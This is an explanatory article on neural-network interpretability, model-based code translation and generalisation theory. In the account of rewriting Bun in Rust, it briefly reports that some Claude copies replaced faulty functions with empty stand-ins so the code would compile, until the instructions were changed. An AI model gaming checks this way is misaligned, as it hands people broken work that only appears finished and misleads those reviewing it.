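Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the circuit in which dog neurons also seemed to represent cars. In his October 2026 essay, he argues that he and his colleagues misread both examples. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

Cammarata now thinks that neuron 4e:55 detects a sharp V shape that opens outwards, and that the whiskers and fur in the old visualisations were partly artefacts. DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), a Chinese press account of his essay, reports that fox faces, rising flames and jets of water also activate the neuron, while soft, round shapes suppress it. 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, another Chinese account, explains that the visualisation method looks for the highest possible activation and can pick up details of cats and dogs because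 ImageNet contains so many of them. Cammarata adjusted the method to stay closer to the activations that real photographs produce, and also looked at what suppresses a neuron most.

Cammarata also reinterprets the supposed dog neurons that receive the car signal. 雷峰网 reports that they respond to symmetrical objects facing the camera directly, whether dogs or cars, and pass this information to later circuits for both. Superposition would require some later neuron to recover the car from this combination of neurons, and Cammarata says none does. He adds that this was the only such circuit he and his colleagues showed, and that he knows of no second published example.

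Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata attributes this to the architecture. He trained a network with the same training data and number of weights but newer design choices, including shortcut connections like those in ResNet. In that network, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable at every size.

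The smaller versions of the network had coarser features. One neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for particular kinds. If networks used superposition to make up for having too few neurons, the smaller ones should have had more neurons that each responded to several unrelated things.

Cammarata tested this more severely by cutting mixed3b, the layer with the curve detectors, from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining InceptionV1 from scratch. According to 雷峰网, all ten neurons were interpretable. One responded to curves and rings in general, replacing ten detectors for separate angles, and two others responded to various circular shapes.

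He suggests that most of the remaining puzzling neurons come from a process he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron begins with one pattern and gradually extends to related ones. 雷峰网 gives the example of a neuron that starts with yellow rapeseed flowers, extends to other yellow things and to dogs in fields of flowers, and eventually responds to broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would find no connection. When Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed its least readable neurons, they seemed to extend to neighbouring patterns in this way.

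The essay also covers language models, and *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), by Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others, makes that part of the case in detail. Most of the published criticism has been about interpretability in general. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it greatly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models. Cammarata accepts that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

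The vision claims also have weak points, because a sufficiently broad description can make almost any group of pictures look related. A V shape fits a cat's face and perhaps the front of a car, but it is less obvious how it fits the furry legs that Olah and colleagues also listed. The fox faces and flames are better evidence if Cammarata predicted that they would activate the neuron than if he found them among images that already had. The chain of resemblances from rapeseed to broccoli needs the same caution, and the most convincing support for it is a record of how the neuron developed during training.

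The extra curve detectors in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* are also evidence that some features do not correspond to single neurons. Cammarata could reply that a curve halfway between two known orientations is closely related to both, so it is not an example of unrelated features sharing neurons. 雷峰网 reports that in Cammarata's tests the features from sparse autoencoders were several times broader than the original neurons, so the autoencoders may create some of the features they find. As DeepTech深科技 notes, nobody has independently reproduced his results, and superposition has theoretical and experimental support beyond the two examples he reinterprets.

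The experiment with the newer architecture is probably his strongest evidence. It shows that a good image classifier need not have many unreadable neurons, whatever explains those in the older one. But readable neurons may still use non-robust features, because people judge what a neuron means from pictures in which they can see something.

### Why training produced these features

With a complete map of InceptionV1's features and circuits, an engineer could explain why a particular photograph got a high score for "car", which changes would lower that score, and which unusual cars the network would miss. The map would not explain why training produced detectors for wheels and windows rather than memorised images of individual cars.

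Experiments that change the training come closer to explaining why a network learns particular features. Geirhos and colleagues trained the same architecture on repainted versions of the photographs, and it came to rely on shape. Cammarata kept the original photographs but changed the architecture, which made the last layer readable. The features therefore depend on both the data and the architecture, but neither experiment explains how gradient descent produces particular detectors from them.

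Recursive generalisation is the idea that features grow as neurons extend from one pattern to similar ones. This would be useful to know, but it leaves open why growing in this way lowers the loss faster than memorising does, and whether it always does. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) considers two theories of where circuits come from, called "prune" and "precipitate", and the idea that circuits compete during training as organisms do in evolution. It concludes that such theories make very different predictions depending on what counts as a circuit, and that researchers do not yet have a definition precise enough to choose between them.

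## How learned features let a model translate code

Translating code is harder than choosing one of 1,000 labels for a new photograph, because the model has to write a whole program and one wrong symbol can stop it from running. If nobody has translated the original program before, the model can't retrieve a finished translation, so it must have learned something about what pieces of code do and how each language expresses them.

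### Learning to translate without translated examples

Until about 2020, most tools for translating code applied hand-written rules. Researchers had also trained models on pairs of equivalent programs in two languages, but few such pairs exist. In *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages*, Lachaux, Roziere and colleagues (2020) trained a transformer called TransCoder without them. They used C++, Java and Python files from public GitHub projects, with nothing marking one piece of code as a translation of another.

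TransCoder has an encoder, which turns code into vectors, and a decoder, which writes code from those vectors. All three languages use the same encoder and decoder. Training had three stages:

1. Masked pretraining. Software hides some of the tokens in a piece of code, and the model predicts them from the rest. The languages have many tokens in common, such as "for", "while", digits, arithmetic signs and the English words in comments. These act as anchors, so that code with a similar meaning gets similar vectors in every language.
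2. Denoising. Software hides, deletes and shuffles tokens in a function, and the model has to write out the original. The first token the decoder receives names the output language, which at this stage is always the language of the input.
3. Back-translation. The model translates a real C++ function into Python, often badly. It then receives its own faulty Python as input and has to produce the original C++. Since a person wrote that C++, the software can compare the output with a correct answer and compute the loss as usual. The same happens in the other direction, and each direction supplies better practice material as it improves.

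The model can translate a little before the third stage. It encodes a Python function, and the decoder starts with the token for C++. This works only if the encoder gives the Python function and its C++ equivalent nearly the same vectors. The translations are poor because the model has not yet been trained to translate.

Lachaux and colleagues tested TransCoder on functions from GeeksforGeeks, a website that solves programming exercises in several languages. They counted a translation as correct if it produced the same output as the website's version on every test input. The table also shows how often at least one of 25 candidate translations was correct.

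| Translation | One attempt | Any of 25 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Java to C++ | 80.9% | 91.6% |
| C++ to Java | 60.9% | 74.8% |
| C++ to Python | 44.5% | 67.2% |
| Java to Python | 35.0% | 68.7% |
| Python to C++ | 32.2% | 57.3% |
| Python to Java | 24.7% | 56.1% |

The model could not have looked up its translations, because the training data contained no translation pairs. Most of its correct translations also differed from the website's versions. From C++ to Java, 60.9% of its translations were correct, but only 3.1% were identical to the website's.

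TransCoder made mistakes that fit this way of learning. It translated Python's "min", applied to a list, into Java's "Math.min", which does not accept a list. *Leveraging Automated Unit Tests for Unsupervised Code Translation* (2021) points out that tokens with different meanings often occur in similar surroundings, and that unlabelled code alone may not teach a model to distinguish them. To address this, it generated tests automatically and trained on translations that passed them. *Program Translation via Code Distillation* (2023) still judged such models unable to handle industrial projects, in which each piece of code depends on many others.

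### One function in two languages

This Python function halves every number in a list and rounds down:

```python
def halve_all(values):
    result = []
    for v in values:
        result.append(v // 2)
    return result
```

A correct version in Rust, a language in which the compiler checks types and memory use before the program runs, looks like this:

```rust
fn halve_all(values: &[i64]) -> Vec<i64> {
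    let mut result = Vec::new();
    for v in values {
        result.push(v.div_euclid(2));
    }
    result
}
```

The translation has to preserve the behaviour. Given 7 and −3, both versions return 3 and −2, in that order.

Much of the text has to change. The Python code has no type annotations, so the translator has to infer that the list holds whole numbers and write "i64", a whole number stored in 64 bits. Python also cleans up memory while the program runs, whereas Rust relies on rules about ownership. The "&" marks the input as borrowed, so the function can read the list without owning it, while ownership of the new list passes to the caller. In Rust, "append" also becomes "push", and the last line needs no "return".

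The division is the easiest part to get wrong. In Rust, "//" starts a comment, so copying it from the Python would comment out the rest of the line, and the compiler would reject the program. Rust's division operator, "/", compiles but rounds towards zero, so halving −3 gives −1 instead of −2. Only a test with a negative odd number would reveal the mistake. To avoid it, a model has to connect the Python symbol with the operation "divide and round down", and then find the Rust expression for that operation.

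TransCoder handled several changes of this kind in a longer function. It inferred the types of all the variables and replaced a Python double-ended queue, and the commands for adding and removing items, with their C++ equivalents. It was less reliable with division, and sometimes wrote "/" in Python where "//" was needed.

### Rewriting whole programs

Models now translate entire programs. Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript, was written mostly in a language called Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner, Bun's creator, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate its 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude.

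He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Then up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each file, one copy wrote the Rust version and two others looked for mistakes.

None of the code worked at first. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and the copies of Claude fixed them in batches. Some began replacing faulty functions with empty stand-ins, which compiled without errors, until Sumner changed the instructions. Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript, so the same tests ran on the old and new versions, with more than a million individual checks on some systems. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on all six platforms. He estimates that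 the work cost about $165,000 and thinks three engineers would have needed a year.

The rewrite still introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, programmers use assertions to check that something is true while a program runs. Zig always runs the code inside Bun's assertions, but the Rust version used a kind of assertion that the compiler removes, along with the code inside it, from the version released to users. One of these assertions also added a file to a list that Bun needed for updating web pages during development, so that feature broke for some users but worked in the Bun developers' own copies.

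GitHub rebuilt the program that runs its Copilot coding agent in a similar way. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) is the company's own account of the move from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Toub led the work, which took about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that it used about $120,000 worth of tokens and roughly three weeks of his time. The team replaced one component at a time and kept releasing new versions. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) adds that colleagues reviewed the changes and built the connections to other languages, but no person read all the new code.

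### What compilers, tests and repeated attempts add

The model writes every candidate translation, and compilers and tests can only reject wrong ones. This filtering can still make a mediocre translator look much better, as the results for TransCoder show. On one attempt, TransCoder did no better than existing tools with handwritten rules, scoring 60.9% against 61.0% from C++ to Java and 35.0% against 38.3% from Java to Python. When it considered ten candidates and returned the one it rated most probable, it scored 65.1% and 49.0%. Its highest scores, 74.8% and 68.7%, required tests to pick the correct translation from 25 candidates.

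Even with 25 attempts per function, TransCoder translated only 57.3% of Python functions into C++ correctly. If each attempt had independently had a 32.2% chance of success on every function, TransCoder would have translated nearly all the functions. The attempts were often small variations on each other, and some functions were probably too hard for the model.

Nobody has measured how much of Bun's translation was right before any checking. The 16,000 compiler errors amount to about one for every 50 lines of the finished Rust, which suggests the first draft was mostly sound. But the count is only a rough guide, because a single mistake can cause several errors and hide others, and because a compiler does not flag mistakes such as a wrong "/".

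Rewriting suits this process unusually well because the old program serves as a specification. But Engineer's Codex notes that agents miss undocumented behaviour in the old program. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a workflow for Claude that tries to expose such gaps. It runs the old and new programs on identical inputs, then plants mistakes in the code to see whether the tests catch them. If someone replaced the careful division in the Rust function with "/" and every test still passed, the tests would be too weak to show that the translation was right.

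The tests can also check a whole program rather than one function at a time. Wang and Sengupta (2026), in *From Translation to Superset*, used a language model to translate a coding agent from 648,000 lines of Rust into 41,000 lines of Python. They used the new agent's scores on public benchmarks to decide what to improve next. These scores measure whether the agent can do its job, which is a looser standard than behaving exactly like the original.

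### Contamination and rare languages

A test is contaminated if its questions or answers were in the training data. Programming tests are especially prone to this because people post solutions to standard exercises all over the web. In *LiveCodeBench* (2024), Jain and colleagues collected programming problems and the dates contest sites published them. Some models did markedly worse on problems published after their training data was collected, which suggests that memorised solutions had raised their scores on older problems.

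TransCoder's test has the same weakness. GeeksforGeeks publishes its solutions, and programmers may have copied some into the GitHub projects used for training. The model could then have memorised the C++ version of a test function, but it would still have had to recognise that a Python function did the same thing, because nothing in the data linked the two. The test also left out some features of the languages, according to *The test set for the TransCoder system* (2020), so TransCoder's accuracy on programs that use them is unknown.

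Contamination is a weaker explanation for the Bun rewrite, because there was no Rust version of Bun for Claude to memorise. Bun's Zig code was public, and part of it began as a line-for-line translation of a Go program, so Claude may have seen that part in two languages. Claude could also have drawn on other Rust programs that solve similar problems, as a human programmer would.

Models have much less code to learn from in rare languages. *MultiPL-E* (Cassano et al., 2022) converted Python exercises into 18 other languages and tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, on them. Codex did as well in several of these languages as in Python, but tended to do worse in languages that are less common in public code. Even a model that learns general patterns needs examples of how each language expresses them, so this result does not show that Codex relied on memorised answers. Zig is much rarer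 than Rust, but the Bun rewrite mainly required Claude to read Zig and write Rust.

### Features shared between languages

If a model represents what code does separately from its syntax, some of the model's features should respond to the same behaviour in several languages. TransCoder showed an early sign of this by learning similar vectors for tokens with similar meanings in C++, Java and Python.

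For *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature that was active on mistakes in Python code, such as a misspelt variable name. It also responded to similar mistakes in C and Scheme, but not to spelling mistakes in ordinary English. The feature causally affected the model's answers. When the researchers forced it to a high value while the model read correct code, the model predicted an error message. When they pushed it far below zero on faulty code, the model predicted what the program would have printed without the mistake.

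In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), Kargaran and colleagues gave two models based on Meta's Llama a few examples and had them translate between 21 pairs of programming languages. When they converted the activations of intermediate layers into the nearest tokens, they often found English words and programming keywords, whichever languages were involved. Neurons specific to one programming language tended to be in the last layers. This is consistent with the middle layers working on shared concepts and the last layers writing them in the required language.

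*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) reports a similar division for human languages. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, it used many of the same features for smallness and opposites in all three, and separate features for the language of the answer. None of these studies traced the translation of a complete program, so they support the "divide and round down" account but don't prove that a model translates code that way.

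### Whether single neurons in language models are readable

Templeton, Lindsey and their colleagues trained extra networks to find features because many researchers thought that the neurons in language models were too tangled to study directly. In 2023, researchers on an OpenAI project that Cammarata started could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons, even by their most generous measure. He now estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. A pole is one side of a neuron, since activations in these models can be positive or negative. He warns that the figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as a single job.

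Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that small sets of neurons can account for particular behaviours. They gave Llama 3.1 8B beginnings of sentences such as "The parents", after which "are" is right and "is" is wrong. They kept a chosen set of neurons, fixed all the others at their average activations, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb survived:

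faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the score of the right verb minus the score of the wrong one. M is the whole model, ∅ is the model with every neuron under study fixed at its average, and C is the same as ∅ except that the chosen neurons are active as normal. If m is 5 for M, 1 for ∅ and 4.8 for C, the faithfulness is (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.95.

Circuits of about 200 neurons were nearly perfectly faithful, matching circuits made from sparse-autoencoder features. Neurons had looked worse in earlier comparisons partly because researchers measured a layer's output after it had mixed its neurons together. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues also repeated one of the 2025 Anthropic experiments and found small groups of neurons that linked a city to its state, an intermediate step in naming the state's capital.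 Changing these neurons' activations changed the model's answer.

Tigges and colleagues studied neurons more generally in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen groups raised the loss by only 2.9%. The researchers then had AI agents write short descriptions of individual neurons. Given only a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random passages with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because a random passage is rarely close to the neuron's subject. In a harder test, they used the description to predict a neuron's strong activations token by token. When the neuron was removed, these predictions repaired 73% of the damage that such a repair could fix. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated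 meanings.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, studied what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct becomes active for both a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to produce "John", as in John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of these had meanings related to the fact.

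In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used readable neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Other researchers look for meaning in groups of neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), for example, searches for groups that support recurring behaviours.

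Tigges and colleagues' figures for weak activations came from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models to find how many neurons each had to keep per token to stop its loss from rising by more than the same 2.9%. The table shows the models without experts.

| Family | Model sizes, in weights | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
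| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. The share for the model that Tigges and colleagues used also depends on the method. Their original figure was 7.8%, but they had left untouched one group of neurons, which processes every token. With that group included, their method kept about 18% of the active neurons, and the best choice of neurons across the whole model kept 12%.

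inneratom-ai also found that in two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router. A neuron that receives only tokens of one kind will look specialised whatever it does. The group has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the router depends less on what the token is.

These results do not contradict the claims about meaning or the 200-neuron circuit. They concern how many neurons a model needs, not whether a person can interpret them, and the circuit explains only why a model prefers one verb form to another. A similarly small circuit might explain a model's choice between two division signs. But preserving everything that goes into predicting one token took 286,000 neurons in the largest Gemma model, and a translated program contains thousands of tokens.

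## Inductive bias: why one fitting solution is preferred to another

Suppose pictures have only three pixels, each black or white, and every picture belongs to class A or class B. Eight pictures are possible, and a training set gives the classes of six. The other two can be labelled in four ways, all consistent with the training set. Whatever a learning method predicts for these two pictures, it will get both right under one labelling, one right under two labellings, and neither right under the fourth. Averaged over the four labellings, it gets one of the two right, the same as tossing a coin.

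The same reasoning works for any number of pictures and is the idea behind the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996. Averaged over all possible labellings, every learning method is equally accurate on examples outside its training set, so a lookup table does as well as ResNet-50. The training data alone gives no basis for preferring one solution that fits it over another.

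The theorem gives every labelling equal weight, and nearly all labellings look like the random ones on which Zhang and colleagues trained their networks. A method can beat chance on the labellings that occur in practice if it does worse than chance on others. Simon and colleagues point out that deep learning must therefore rely on properties shared by the datasets on which it succeeds. The method also needs an inductive bias that suits those properties.

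### Restrictions and preferences

A hard inductive bias rules some solutions out. Weight sharing, for example, stops a convolutional filter from detecting edges on the left of a picture and curves on the right. A soft bias leaves every solution available but favours some over others.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, illustrates the difference with polynomials, which are functions of the form w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² and so on. Allowing only low powers of x would be a hard bias. Wilson allows high powers but adds a penalty that grows with the power:

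loss = data fit + Σ γʲ wⱼ², with γ greater than 1

The line y = x and the curve y = 3x − 3x² + x³ both pass through the training points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), but at x = 3 the line gives 3 and the curve gives 9. With γ = 10, the penalty is 10 × 1² = 10 for the line and 10 × 3² + 100 × 3² + 1,000 × 1² = 1,990 for the curve. Of all the cubic curves through the three points, the one with the lowest penalty is almost the straight line and gives 2.94 at x = 3. If a fourth training point at (3, 9) ruled out the line and the data-fit term had enough weight, the model could still switch to the curve, which a model restricted to straight lines could not do.

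Wilson compared a second-order polynomial and two 15th-order polynomials, one with the penalty and one without, on three problems with training sets of various sizes. The penalised polynomial did at least as well as the others every time. A 150th-order version gave sensible curves for structured data and could also fit pure noise exactly.

Engineers can soften the bias of a convolutional network in the same way, by starting with a fully connected network and penalising both the weights that a convolution lacks and differences between weights that a convolution would share. Wilson describes earlier work on a network with a soft preference for rotational symmetry. The network did about as well on molecules as one with the symmetry built in, and much better on data where the symmetry was only approximate or absent.

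The recipe for ResNet-50 includes weight decay but no penalty specifically on complicated functions. If the trained network is simple in some useful sense, most of the preference for simple solutions must come from the architecture, the update rule or the number of weights.

### Counting what a network could fit

Like Rademacher complexity, the VC dimension (named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis) measures a whole class of functions, not just the one that training finds. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way using two labels. Straight lines on a page have a VC dimension of 3, because they can separate any three points that don't lie in a row in all eight ways, but cannot separate any set of four points in all sixteen.

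Lafon and Thomas (2021), in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning*, give the resulting bound. For a class with VC dimension V and n training examples, the largest gap between training error and true error for any function in the class is, on average, at most

4 √( V ln(n + 1) / n )

A linear classifier with 100 features has a VC dimension of at most 101. If it is trained on as many examples as ImageNet has training images, the bound is 0.13. But a network that can fit every labelling of its n training images has a VC dimension of at least n, so its bound is at least 4√ln(n + 1), or about 15 for ImageNet. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this bound is vacuous, meaning that it rules out no possible error rate.

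The usual Rademacher bound on the true error is the training error plus twice the Rademacher complexity and a small extra term. For networks that can fit random labels, this bound guarantees only that the error is below roughly 200%. *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* (2025) uses that figure as its example of a meaningless guarantee.

Both bounds have to cover the worst function in the class, even if training never finds it. A network that can fit any labelling can also compute a function that gets every training image right and nearly every other image wrong, so neither bound can give a useful guarantee. Both measures are also the same whether the labels are true or random, because the network could compute the same functions in either case.

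### A bound based on description length

The countable-hypothesis bound gives each function its own guarantee. Before seeing the data, the researcher assigns every function h a share P(h), with all the shares adding up to at most 1. A computer stores each weight with limited precision, so the number of functions is finite, though enormous. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function then satisfies

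true error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

The proof takes three steps:

1. For a single function chosen in advance, the true error exceeds the training error by more than t with a probability of at most e^(−2nt²). This is Hoeffding's inequality, which also limits how far the share of heads in n coin tosses can stray from its expected value.
2. Allow each function a failure probability of δP(h). Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to δP(h) and solving for t gives the square root above.
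3. The failure probabilities add up to at most δ. The chance that any function breaks its own limit is therefore at most δ, and the function that training finds is one of them, however training finds it.

The shares must not depend on the training data, or the researcher could assign the whole of P to the trained network. A common choice is P(h) = 2^(−K), where K is the Kolmogorov complexity of h, the number of bits in the shortest program that produces h. Nobody can compute K in general, but the size of any file that reproduces h is an upper limit on it, apart from small corrections.

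Suppose a network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images can be described in 100,000 bits. If δ is 0.05, the square root is √((69,315 + 3) / 2,560,000), or about 0.16. If the network made no training errors, its true error would be at most about 16%, with 95% confidence. For a description of 80 million bits, the square root is about 4.7, which is useless as a bound because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Even 80 million bits is only about 3 bits per weight for ResNet-50, roughly a tenth of the size of its usual weight file. For the square root to be below 1, the description must be shorter than about 3.7 million bits, or one bit for every seven weights.

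A network that fits random labels cannot have a short description. Anyone with the images and the network could recover all the labels, and recording 1.28 million random choices among 1,000 classes takes about 12.8 million bits. The square root is then at least 1.86. Unlike the VC dimension, description length can distinguish a network that has learned a pattern from one that has memorised noise.

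PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend the idea from one function to a distribution of functions, Q. They penalise Q by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from P, which measures how far Q departs from the shares set in advance. If 1,024 functions with equal shares all perform equally well, a description need not specify which one to use, which saves 10 bits. Flat solutions, whose weights can change slightly without raising the loss, save bits in this way.

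These bounds have been informative for real networks. Wilson cites a 2022 result by Sanae Lotfi and colleagues, who proved with at least 95% confidence that a network with millions of weights had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. One way to get such a short description is to let training move the weights in only a few fixed directions, so the file needs only one number per direction. Other researchers have obtained non-vacuous bounds for language models with billions of weights.

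### Fitting noise at little cost

A model can fit the noise in its training data exactly and still predict well, which is called benign overfitting. Statistics textbooks used to warn that a model with no training error would predict badly because it had fitted that noise. In a related pattern called double descent, test error first falls as a model grows, then rises as the model becomes just large enough to fit its training data, and falls again as it grows further.

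A linear model shows how both can happen. Each example has 100 features, which are independent random numbers, and the target is a weighted sum of them plus some noise. The squares of the true weights add up to 1, and the noise has a variance of 0.04. The model sees 40 examples and uses only some of the features, picked at random. With more than 40 features, infinitely many settings of its weights fit the examples exactly. The model takes the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, called the minimum-norm solution:

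ŵ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

X is the table of feature values, with one row per example, and y is the list of targets. The figures below follow from a formula that Lafon and Thomas give for the average squared error on new examples. The last column shows the part of that error that comes from fitting noise in the training targets.

| Features used | Average squared error on new examples | Part due to fitted noise |
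|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 0 |
| 20 | 1.72 | 0.04 |
| 38 | 25.7 | 1.5 |
| 40 | infinite | infinite |
| 42 | 25.4 | 1.6 |
| 60 | 1.57 | 0.08 |
| 80 | 0.89 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.03 |

With 40 features and 40 examples, only one setting of the weights fits, and it may need very large weights to fit small errors in the targets. Suppose two examples have feature values (1, 1) and (1, 1.1), and both targets should be 1. The correct weights are 1 and 0. If the second target is mistakenly recorded as 1.1, the only exact fit has weights 0 and 1. The features the model leaves out act like extra noise, and they cause most of the error near the peak.

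With 100 features, the model still fits every noisy target exactly. But it can now spread the noise over many small weights, whose effects largely cancel on a new example. Fitting the noise adds 1.6 to the error with 42 features but only 0.03 with 100.

More features do not always help, though. If the model also used 900 features that had nothing to do with the target, its error would rise from 0.67 to 1.00, hardly better than ignoring the data. The fitted noise would add even less error, but the minimum-norm solution would spread the useful signal over the irrelevant features too. A preference for small weights works only when it suits the data, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies. The example also has no first descent, because each feature carries so little of the signal that adding a few raises the error overall.

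Neural networks show the same peak. Lafon and Thomas reproduce results for 18-layer ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels wrong. Test error rose and then fell again as the networks became wider. Lafon and Thomas consider the full mechanism in deep networks an open question.

### Wilson's case that old theory is enough

Wilson argues that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". Models outside deep learning can also overfit with little harm, show double descent and succeed with more weights than examples. Physicists had described double descent by 1989. A penalised polynomial can fit noise, but its penalty still favours a straight line when the data lie on one.

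Wilson also repeats the noisy-label experiment of Zhang and colleagues with a Gaussian process, an older statistical method that predicts from the similarity between a new example and the training examples. The Gaussian process fitted all the CIFAR-10 training labels, including the wrong ones. Its accuracy on new images was reasonable and fell steadily as the number of wrong labels increased.

The theory behind Wilson's explanation is also old. Ray Solomonoff proposed giving more weight to shorter programs in 1964, and PAC-Bayes bounds date from the 1990s. Zhang and colleagues had written that nobody had found a precise formal measure under which large networks are simple. Wilson proposes compressed size as that measure, and on this view parameter count is not a good measure of complexity. In some recent work, the bounds became tighter as networks grew, because the larger networks could be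 compressed into smaller files after training.

This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that fitting random labels makes generalisation paradoxical, because a method that can fit anything can still prefer simple solutions. Wilson does not claim that deep learning is fully understood, however. He wrote the polynomial's penalty himself, so the example does not show what preference ResNet-50 has.

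### Why trained networks are compressible

A researcher calculates the description-length bound from a trained network's number of training errors and the measured size of its compressed file. If the file is small, the network will generalise, but the proof does not explain why training led to a network with a small file, because it applies equally well to a network found by luck.

Wilson calls it an open question why larger models seem to be more strongly biased towards compressible solutions. He suggests that flat solutions take up a growing share of the space of possible weights as networks get larger, which would make them easier to find. He also doubts that the randomness of SGD is needed, citing experiments with full-batch training and with randomly guessed weights. Simon and colleagues accept that networks are biased towards simple functions and that learning may amount to compression,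 but they still want to explain how the architecture, the data and the training process bring this about.

Wilson's explanation combines a theorem, which is a generalisation bound, with the claim that trained networks have short descriptions. The blog post *Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?* objects that a generalisation bound is not a scientific explanation, because it is a mathematical truth that no experiment could refute. That is right about the theorem, but researchers can test the claim about short descriptions by trying to compress trained networks. A successful attempt supports the claim, though a failed one would not refute it, since a better method might succeed.

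### Generalising without a short description

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested generalisation bounds that replace the number of weights with the sizes of the weights and how far they moved during training. They trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits, updating the weights after every example, until 99% of the training images were correct by a wide margin. Test error fell roughly in proportion to 1/m^0.43, where m is the number of training examples, while the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. At these rates, 16 times as many examples would reduce test error to less than a third and increase the bounds more than sixfold, so the bounds cannot explain why more data improved the networks. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

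They then proved that bounds based on uniform convergence can fail. Uniform convergence means that, for all but a small fraction of possible training sets, training error is close to true error for every function in a class at once. Researchers had hoped to make these bounds work by restricting the class to the functions that gradient descent finds.

The counterexample is a linear classifier for two classes, labelled +1 and −1. In each example, a few coordinates indicate the class and a very large number contain only noise. The classifier starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step for each training example. Its output for an example of class +1 should be positive:

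- For a new example, the informative coordinates contribute 4 and the noise contributes almost nothing, because it is unrelated to the noise in the training set. The answer is right.
- For a training example, the noise contributes about another 32, because the weights contain a copy of that example's noise. The output is about 36, which is also right.
- If someone reverses the sign of the noise in a training example but keeps its label, the noise contributes about −32. The output is about −28, which is wrong.

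The classifier therefore gets almost every new example right but fails on the entire reversed training set. Reversing the noise does not change its probability, so the reversed set is as likely as the original. A uniform bound can ignore only one small collection of training sets, which must be the same for every classifier in the class. Each classifier fails on a different set, so the bound cannot ignore all of these sets. Even when the class contains only classifiers that training produces, all with a test error below a small ε, the best possible bound is at least 1 − ε.

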